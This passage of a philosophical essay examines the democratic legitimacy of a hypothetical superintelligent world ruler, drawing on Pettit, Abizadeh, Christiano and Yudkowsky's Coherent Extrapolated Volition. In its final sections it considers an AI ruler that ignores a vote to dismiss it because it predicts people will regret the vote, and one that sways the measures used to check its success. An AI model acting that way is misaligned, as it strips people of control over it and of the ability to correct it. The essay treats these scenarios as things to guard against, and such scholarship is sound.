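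On Beckman's account, whether the islanders are subject to the ruler's authority depends on what the ruler claims. At the perimeter, it makes a decision for them and expects them to comply, so they are subject to its authority there. If it also claims a right to govern the island itself but chooses not to exercise it, as India does with North Sentinel, it arguably still claims authority over the islanders. But if it gives up any right to govern them and simply keeps the power to invade, it claims no authority over the island, and the islanders have no democratic claim on it there.

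Republicans would say that the islanders are under the ruler's power all the time, because it could return whenever it liked. David Owen has defended a republican reading of the all-subjected principle, on which people need a say because it protects them from domination. Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave can't become free by flattering his master, even if flattery makes interference less likely. Like the slave, the islanders would have a reason to keep the ruler happy. They might avoid a technology or religion they thought it disliked, even though it had never mentioned either.

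The republican answer best explains what is wrong with the islanders' position. On the enforcement account, they would gain a claim to a say over life on the island only when the ruler resumed enforcement there, when they would be poorly placed to negotiate. But the republican answer doesn't show that they should have votes. The United States could invade Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948, but hardly anyone concludes that Costa Ricans should vote for the American president. A more natural response is to look for treaties, courts and allies that would make an invasion difficult.

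Votes would do little for the islanders anyway. If the whole world voted on whether the ruler should return, they would have one vote in every 160 million. Making the ruler unable to return would protect them far better than giving them votes.

### What could bind the ruler

Hobbes gave a reason in *Leviathan* (1651) for doubting that a sovereign can bind itself. Whoever can bind himself can also release himself, so someone obligated only to himself isn't bound. An ordinary promise is different, because only the person who receives it can release the promiser. The ruler's promise to the islanders may therefore create a moral obligation that a well-intentioned ruler would take seriously, but the ruler would still be the only one enforcing it.

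States often keep their promises because other governments may otherwise refuse to trade with them or stop believing what they say. The ruler doesn't need anyone's trade, and people who stopped trusting it would still have to live under it.

The ruler could instead destroy its means of reaching the island, for example by dismantling every ship and machine that could get there. This is more convincing than a promise, but a superintelligent ruler can rebuild what it has dismantled. If rebuilding took two years, the islanders would have two years' warning, which would help only if they could use that time to respond.

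Pettit's *On the People's Terms* suggests giving the islanders control of the limit. He imagines a man who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells her to return it only at a day's notice. If he asks for a drink and she refuses, she interferes with his choice but doesn't dominate him, because she acts on terms that he set and can change. Similarly, the islanders could hold a code that the ruler's machines need to cross the perimeter.

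For this to work, the ruler would have to be unable to build a machine that ignored the code. Someone else, whether the islanders or a second AI system of comparable strength, would need enough power to stop the ruler from building one. The island would then be a real outside. But the ruler would no longer be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because it couldn't control everything that might threaten its supremacy. So the ruler can create an outside only by giving up part of the supremacy that made it everyone's ruler.

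The ruler has good reasons to hesitate before giving up its ability to return. The islanders might make the engineered virus that it exists to prevent. Or 49 of them might enslave the other one, and a ruler that couldn't return couldn't rescue her. But any power strong enough to rescue her could also conquer the island. One compromise would let the ruler return only if an islander asked for help and an independent group of people confirmed that the request was genuine. That would be better than leaving the decision to the ruler, but the islanders would still have to rely on the ruler to obey the group.

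### Deciding whether to create the ruler

It would be much easier to limit the ruler's reach before it existed. But the all-subjected principle in its simplest form gives nobody a say at that point, because nobody is subject to a ruler that hasn't been built. Once it exists, everyone is subject to it and gets a say, but that may be too late to undo its creation.

Goodin and Arrhenius's conditional version avoids this problem by counting the people who *would be* subject if a proposal passed. For a worldwide ruler, that means everyone. A laboratory that built such a ruler alone would have left humanity out of the most important choice, whether to build it, even if the laboratory sincerely instructed the ruler to follow humanity's choice from then on.

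Counting prospective subjects is harder when there are several proposals. Suppose people are considering a ruler for the whole world, a ruler for one region of 500 million people, or no ruler at all. If everyone who might become subject may vote on every option, the whole world votes on all three. Suppose the worldwide ruler is eliminated first. The people of the region then reject the regional ruler by 450 million to 50 million, but it passes because the other 7.5 billion, who would never live under it, support it by 4.5 billion to 3 billion. To avoid this, we should ask separately who would be subject under each proposal, and only the region's people should vote on the regional ruler.

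Both methods give everyone a vote on a worldwide ruler, and the harder question is how many must agree. If a majority creates a ruler with no outside, the minority has to live under it too. Locke thought that any number of people could form a political community without asking anyone else, but his reason was that the others remained as free as before, and here they wouldn't. Requiring unanimity would give every person on Earth a veto, and even if only one in a million refused, there would be 8,000 objectors.

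The founders could go a long way towards meeting Locke's condition by leaving the objectors somewhere to live that the ruler couldn't reach. This would make the ruler easier to justify from the start. The promised island wouldn't count as such a place, because the ruler could take it back.

Agné (2008) noted in *We the People and the Others* that democratic theorists usually assume people should establish their own political orders. In *Why democracy must be global*, Agné (2010) argued that people outside a new order's boundaries should take part in founding it, as well as those inside. He thinks a decision can be democratically legitimate even if they still disagree about the boundaries, provided it comes from a global procedure that equally includes everyone capable of contesting it.

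For a worldwide ruler, Agné's view and the rule about prospective subjects include the same living people, since nobody lives outside its boundaries. They differ over the regional ruler, where Agné would also include the neighbours. This has some merit, because the neighbours would have to live next to a superintelligent ruler that might expand. But if a global majority can decide, his procedure could produce the same result as the vote in which outsiders imposed a ruler on the region.

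Tushnet (2012), in *Democratic Founding*, replied that Agné had built a strong and puzzling conceptual claim on a weaker empirical one. Tushnet thinks other nations can obviously sometimes help to create a legitimate state, for example by keeping the peace while rival groups inside the territory work out who "the people" are. Even this modest help would be missing at the founding of a worldwide ruler, because there would be no uninvolved nation to provide it. If the ruler kept the peace instead, it would be supervising people's decision about whether to create it.

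In *Global Democracy: In the Beginning* (2010), Goodin took a more relaxed view of how a global democracy might begin. He pointed out that national democracies weren't very democratic at first but became more so, and he thought a global one could develop the same way. On this view, a founding that leaves many people out is acceptable if it leads to something better.

Goodin's chapter in Fung and Gray describes a less encouraging episode. Before Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832, a radical newspaper, the *Poor Man's Guardian*, trusted that those who gained their freedom would help others gain theirs. But once middle-class people had the vote, they wanted to preserve institutions they had attacked. Workers got the vote later, after decades of organising and protest. People left out of the ruler's founding could organise too, but they couldn't threaten the ruler or withhold anything it needed.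 Their inclusion would depend on the ruler and the people it already consulted, so gradual inclusion is much riskier than it was in Britain.

Nili (2017), in *Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform*, considers the boundary problem a distraction from the case for global reform. Nobody needs a theory of the demos to know that racist government is wrong, and asking whether a racist ruling group is democratic among its own members adds nothing. Nili similarly thinks that the needs of poor and oppressed people give rich countries strong reasons to admit them, whether or not they belong to an unbounded demos.

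Nili also tries to show that Abizadeh's argument leads to an absurd conclusion. Some philosophers think citizens should obey laws they dislike because everyone had an equal say in making them. If respect for foreigners' equality requires giving them a say over border controls, a state that denies them one is violating equality on a huge scale. All its laws, including its tax laws, then lose their claim to obedience. Nili thinks this goes too far for an otherwise decent democracy with ordinary border controls. But the same conclusion seems reasonable about a ruler that a few people created without consulting the rest. Its later laws might be fair, and people might have good reasons to follow many of them, but having had an equal say wouldn't be one of those reasons until the ruler gave everyone one, including over whether it should continue to rule.

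Nili's broader point still applies to the founding. Much of the case against creating a ruler with no outside doesn't depend on who votes on it. Even if every living adult voted in favour, the ruler might be impossible to remove, and people born later would have no way to escape its mistakes.

Other arrangements may also deal with the problems that make such a ruler attractive. In the version of his paper in Bowman's collection, Miller says international rules can be legitimate when states negotiate them, even if nobody can put them under direct democratic control. A treaty on engineered viruses would be harder to enforce than the ruler's ban, and some governments might cheat. But the states that signed it could later amend it or withdraw.

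## What a say would have to consist of

A ruler that sent its questions to people's phones would miss a herder in northern Kenya who doesn't have one. It could predict her answers instead, and a superintelligent ruler might know her well enough to get most of them right. It could do the same for everyone else, including people who never vote, and then try to follow humanity's choice without asking anyone. Whether this would give the herder a say depends on whether she must take part in the decision or the ruler need only take her into account.

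### Hypothetical and actual justification

Abizadeh thinks liberals and democrats require different kinds of justification. Liberal justification can be hypothetical, because it concerns the content of the reasons for a law. Democratic justification concerns the process of making the law, so it has to be actual, and an enlightened autocrat's just laws still lack democratic legitimacy.

He suggests two reasons why taking part might matter even when the laws are good. People may need political power to protect their autonomy against coercion, or a person may be autonomous under a law only if she can see herself as one of its authors. He doesn't choose between them, but they have different implications for a well-intentioned superintelligence. The need for protection is less pressing while the ruler's intentions stay good, but the need for authorship doesn't weaken. Even if the ruler predicted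 exactly which laws people would write, they wouldn't be the authors, just as a novelist wouldn't have written her next book if someone else predicted it word for word and published it.

Abizadeh allows that representatives might be enough, so that not everyone has to take part in person. One could therefore argue that the ruler's model of the herder represents her. But she would neither choose the model nor be able to replace it, whereas voters choose their member of parliament and can elect someone else next time.

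### Acting on what people would want

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed an AI that would act on predictions of this kind. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A, but his *volition* is for box B, because he would ask for box B if he knew the facts.

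The AI would extend this idea to all of humanity. It would model people's minds in as much detail as it needed and work out what they would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. If they were too unpredictable or contradictory, it would leave the matter open, ask a programmer or shut itself down.

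Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, not just on how many people hold them, so a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier for people's wishes to block an action than to bring one about, though later in the same document he decided that these rules might not belong in the AI's starting design. He meant the whole scheme as a starting point that humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace. He expected people to vote directly once they were wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions.

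The scheme has an advantage over voting, which counts only the people who turn up. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) describes a vote in the Swiss town of Aarau in which 1,703 of 14,310 eligible people (about 12%) took part. The paper considers AI representatives as a way to include the rest. A ruler that modelled everyone would include the herder, people too ill to vote and people too frightened of their neighbours to vote honestly.

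Yudkowsky also argues from fairness. Suppose that terrorists were programming a superintelligence and sincerely wanted advice on how to avoid a terrible mistake. They wouldn't accept advice to adopt your values, so the best you could do would be to tell them to include everyone and not rely on their own present opinions. He thinks he should follow the same advice, and that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. In a mailing-list post that June, he wrote that if the system worked, humanity's volition would itself make the decisions about the AI's code, rather than being something external that the AI tried to satisfy. On this view, humanity would be governing itself through the AI.

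A model that includes everyone may still represent some people less accurately than others. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models, the systems behind chatbots, predicted people's political preferences. They were more accurate for participants who described themselves as younger, liberal and more educated. The imagined ruler would predict preferences far better than current systems, but people it misjudged might still have no way to find out.

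There may also be no single correct answer about what people want for the model to find. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, compare several ways of measuring what a public wants. An ordinary poll records people's immediate answers, whereas a deliberative poll records what a sample thinks after learning about the subject and discussing it. They argue that no collective will exists independently of such procedures, so each method gives at best a reasonable picture of it. They would use AI summaries of public opinion to help people think, but not to make binding decisions. Yudkowsky admits that the programmers' choice of starting point could have a huge effect on humanity's future. If different reasonable starting points led to different results, the programmers would have partly chosen what counted as humanity's wishes.

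The most serious objection concerns disagreement with the AI. Yudkowsky says he wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred himself protested. Between humans, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, but he thinks an AI calls for different precautions. When a reader asked what would happen if someone disagreed with the system, he guessed that complete silence from the AI might be appropriate, because arguing with people or showing them its reasoning might discourage them from working out their own philosophies. He adds that the system would have no moral authority, so nobody would have to change their mind. The herder could therefore disagree as much as she liked, but her objection would change the outcome only if the AI judged that it matched what she would want on reflection.

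She also could not dismiss the system. Yudkowsky would let the programmers stop it, or let them appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. Both safeguards would end once the AI was irrevocably in motion. After that, the AI would still shut down if humanity's extrapolated wishes were against it, but the AI itself would work out those wishes. He accepts that 80% of the extrapolated population might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refuses to rule this out with a bill of rights, because that would impose the programmers' own morality on everyone.

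Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, identify another loss when AI systems vote on people's behalf. People often change their views by arguing with those who disagree, but a proxy that learns someone's preferences from a survey treats those preferences as fixed. Yudkowsky tries to avoid this by having the AI simulate how people would influence one another as they grew up together. But a simulated argument changes only the simulated people's minds, so the actual people would live under a policy they might have accepted after conversations they never had.

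Modelling takes people into account, perhaps more thoroughly than any government has, but it doesn't give them a say. The ruler could come closer to giving the herder a say by showing her its prediction and letting her correct it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* describes a similar design, in which each citizen controls a personal AI agent that could vote for them. The agent would be much more like a representative if the herder could inspect it, overrule it and switch it off. She would still need to understand what it was voting on.

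### When nobody can follow the ruler's reasons

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether moral experts or the people affected should determine an AI's values. They argue that we would be justified in imposing values if we knew for certain that they were right. But reasonable people disagree about what is right, and even about whether moral facts exist. Giving people a say is supposed to provide a political justification where a theoretical one is missing.

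They doubt that this argument is complete. Its defenders must show that an AI's values can coerce people, that such coercion would be illegitimate, that a democratic procedure would make it legitimate, and that relying on experts couldn't do the same. The imagined ruler clearly can coerce people, but its intelligence raises a new difficulty, because discovering the moral truth might seem to supply the missing justification. Everyone else, however, would have to take its word that it had discovered it. Rost also cites the philosopher David Estlund's point that knowing better than other people doesn't by itself make someone their boss.

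Rost distinguishes two reasons why people might not understand such a ruler. They may lack the tools to see its reasoning, a problem that better technology might fix, or they may be able to see all of it and still be unable to follow it. A judge's 200-page opinion is hard to read, but a determined reader can follow it because the judge thinks much as she does. The ruler could restrict itself to reasons that humans can follow, but it would then lose much of the ability that made it worth having.

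One alternative is to judge the ruler by its results, as people trust a surgeon whose patients recover. Rost thinks this is the most promising route to legitimacy, but it requires some idea of what would have happened without the ruler. If the ruler governs everyone, there is no independent country to compare with. The ruler might also understand the measures of its success better than anyone who used them to check its work, and could influence those measures.

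Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people need reasons they can understand and evaluate, or credible substitutes for them, because otherwise even accurate decisions will seem arbitrary. This requirement may be easier to meet than it seems, because people can sometimes understand a decision well enough to object to it without understanding the reasoning behind it. If the ruler wants to close a pasture for ten years because of a climate forecast that no human can check, the herder can still understand that she would lose the pasture, explain how that would affect her and say whether she would accept another one instead. Yudkowsky similarly hoped that an AI would settle on a few background rules that people could learn in a reasonable time.

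This doesn't help if people can't understand what a decision would do to them. If the ruler proposed a thousand connected changes to the economy, and the herder couldn't understand how they would affect her life, the ruler would learn very little from her vote in favour. A ruler that wanted people to have a say would therefore have a reason to prefer policies they could understand, even if those policies were somewhat less effective.

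### One vote among six billion

Even if everyone understands the question, a single vote in a worldwide referendum may seem worthless. The simplest way to estimate its value is to calculate the chance that it breaks a tie. Suppose *n* other people vote, where *n* is an even number, and each decides by tossing a fair coin. The chance that they split evenly is about √(2/(π*n*)). With 100 million voters, it is about 1 in 12,500. With 6 billion, roughly the number of adults in the world, it is about 1 in 97,000, so an electorate 60 times as large makes a tie only about eight times less likely.

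These figures are very sensitive to the assumption that voters are independent and equally likely to vote yes or no. The table shows how the figures change if each voter leans very slightly towards yes, or if nobody knows in advance which way the voters lean.

| How the others vote | 100 million voters | 6 billion voters |
|---|---|---|
| Each has exactly a 50% chance of voting yes | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 97,000 |
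| Each has a 50.01% chance of voting yes | 1 in 93,000 | 1 in 10⁵⁷ |
| All have the same chance of voting yes, equally likely to be anything from 45% to 55% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 600 million |

A lean of one hundredth of a percentage point is enough to make a tie among 6 billion people practically impossible. The last row is more realistic because it assumes that people don't know exactly how others will vote, which is usually true. On that assumption, the chance of a tie is inversely proportional to the size of the electorate.

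But when voters lean slightly toward one answer, the group can be very powerful while each member's vote is almost worthless. Suppose a question has a right answer and each of 100 million independent voters has a 50.1% chance of choosing it. The right answer will win by about 200,000 votes on average, and chance typically shifts the margin by only about 10,000, so the majority will almost certainly be right. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. Steingrüber and Baum warn that real voters almost never meet its assumptions of independence and competence.

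The chance of breaking a tie is a poor measure of whether someone has a say. The equal opportunity for influence that Song requires also depends on people's money, knowledge and motivation. People gain influence partly by persuading others to vote with them. If 200,000 people voted together and the rest of the 6 billion tossed coins, the group would get its way about 199 times out of 200. In practice, the rest wouldn't vote at random, and they might all vote against the group.

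### Losing every time

Suppose 6 billion people vote on 100 questions, and 90% of them win each vote. If a different tenth of the population loses each time, everyone might win about 90 times. If the same 600 million people always lose, the other 5.4 billion win all 100 times. Both cases have the same voting rule, the same turnout and an average of 90 wins per person.

In the second case, the 600 million want schools to teach in their own languages and everyone else wants one world language. The 600 million have equal votes and may have had every chance to argue for this, but they keep losing and cannot leave.

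In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano bases democracy's authority on public equality, which, as Rost explains it, requires institutions to treat people as equals in ways that those people can recognise. Christiano thinks democracy's authority reaches one of its limits when a minority always loses, because an equal vote is no longer enough to show its members that others are treating them as equals. According to Lazar and Manuali, a majority vote is simple and open, so the losing side can see that it lost fairly, but this is a weaker reason to accept the result when the same people lose every time. They favour majority voting with constitutional protections for persistent minorities.

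Christiano also argues that equal votes are appropriate when people live in a "common world", where nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are connected with nearly all of everyone else's. Residents of a modern state usually do, because they share courts, schools, markets and taxes. Their stakes may then roughly balance out across decisions, as in Goodin's argument about legislatures, so equal votes are fair. In a 2010 essay on international institutions, Christiano doubted that the world as a whole met this condition, since people in different countries had very unequal stakes in global decisions.

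A superintelligent ruler wouldn't create a common world just by ruling everyone. If it only prevented murder and the building of terrible weapons, the herder's interests would be barely more connected to those of a dentist in Lisbon than they are now. Their interests would be much more closely connected if it ran the world's schools, housing and employment, and the case for giving them equal votes would be stronger. But the 600 million could share a common world with everyone else and still lose every vote, so the common world condition can support an equal vote but doesn't show that an equal vote is enough.

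### Vetoes, reserved matters and dismissal

A veto would let the 600 million block a rule that closed their schools, but it would only help them keep what they already had. If a rule had already switched their schools to the world language, the 600 million would need the power to change it. They would have that power if schooling were a reserved matter, one the ruler had to leave to them. This would take schooling off the ruler's agenda for that group only. Someone would still have to decide who belonged to the group, and some members might prefer the world language and lose every vote within the group.

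A right to object is weaker than either. Under the European Union's "yellow card" procedure, national parliaments can object that a proposed law should be left to the member states. If enough of them do, the European Commission must review the proposal but may keep it. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to strike and similar action. The Commission withdrew it, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support among national governments. A ruler that promised only to review people's objections could likewise leave its decisions unchanged.

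Revocable authority would add the power to dismiss the ruler, and its effect would depend on whether the ruler stayed or went by default. Suppose 48% of adults want the ruler to continue, 48% want it to go and 4% don't vote. The ruler stays if its authority lasts until a majority of all adults revoke it, but goes if its authority expires unless a majority of all adults renew it. Regular expiry would therefore make the ruler depend on continuing support, but it wouldn't protect the 600 million if everyone else kept voting for renewal. They would be safer if renewal also required their agreement, though they could then end a government that nine tenths of humanity wanted to keep.

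Rost points out that a formal power to override the ruler is worth little if people can't use it in practice. Rome sometimes appointed a dictator for up to six months in an emergency. One such dictator, Cincinnatus, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days in 458 BC and then resigned. He lived among people who expected him to give up his power and could have punished him for keeping it. The superintelligent ruler would face no such pressure, so a vote to dismiss it would work only if it chose to obey.

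The rule for dismissal would still help a well-intentioned ruler by specifying what counts as humanity saying no. Suppose 55% vote to end the ruler's authority, but the ruler's models predict that 80% of people will regret this within ten years. If the ruler treats the vote as Fred's mistaken request for box A, it will stay, and people can dismiss it only when it already agrees with them. The power of dismissal is real only if the vote overrides the prediction. The ruler could publish its forecast beforehand, and the rule could require a second vote a year later in case the first was rash. If people voted the same way again, the ruler would have to go, even if its forecast was right.
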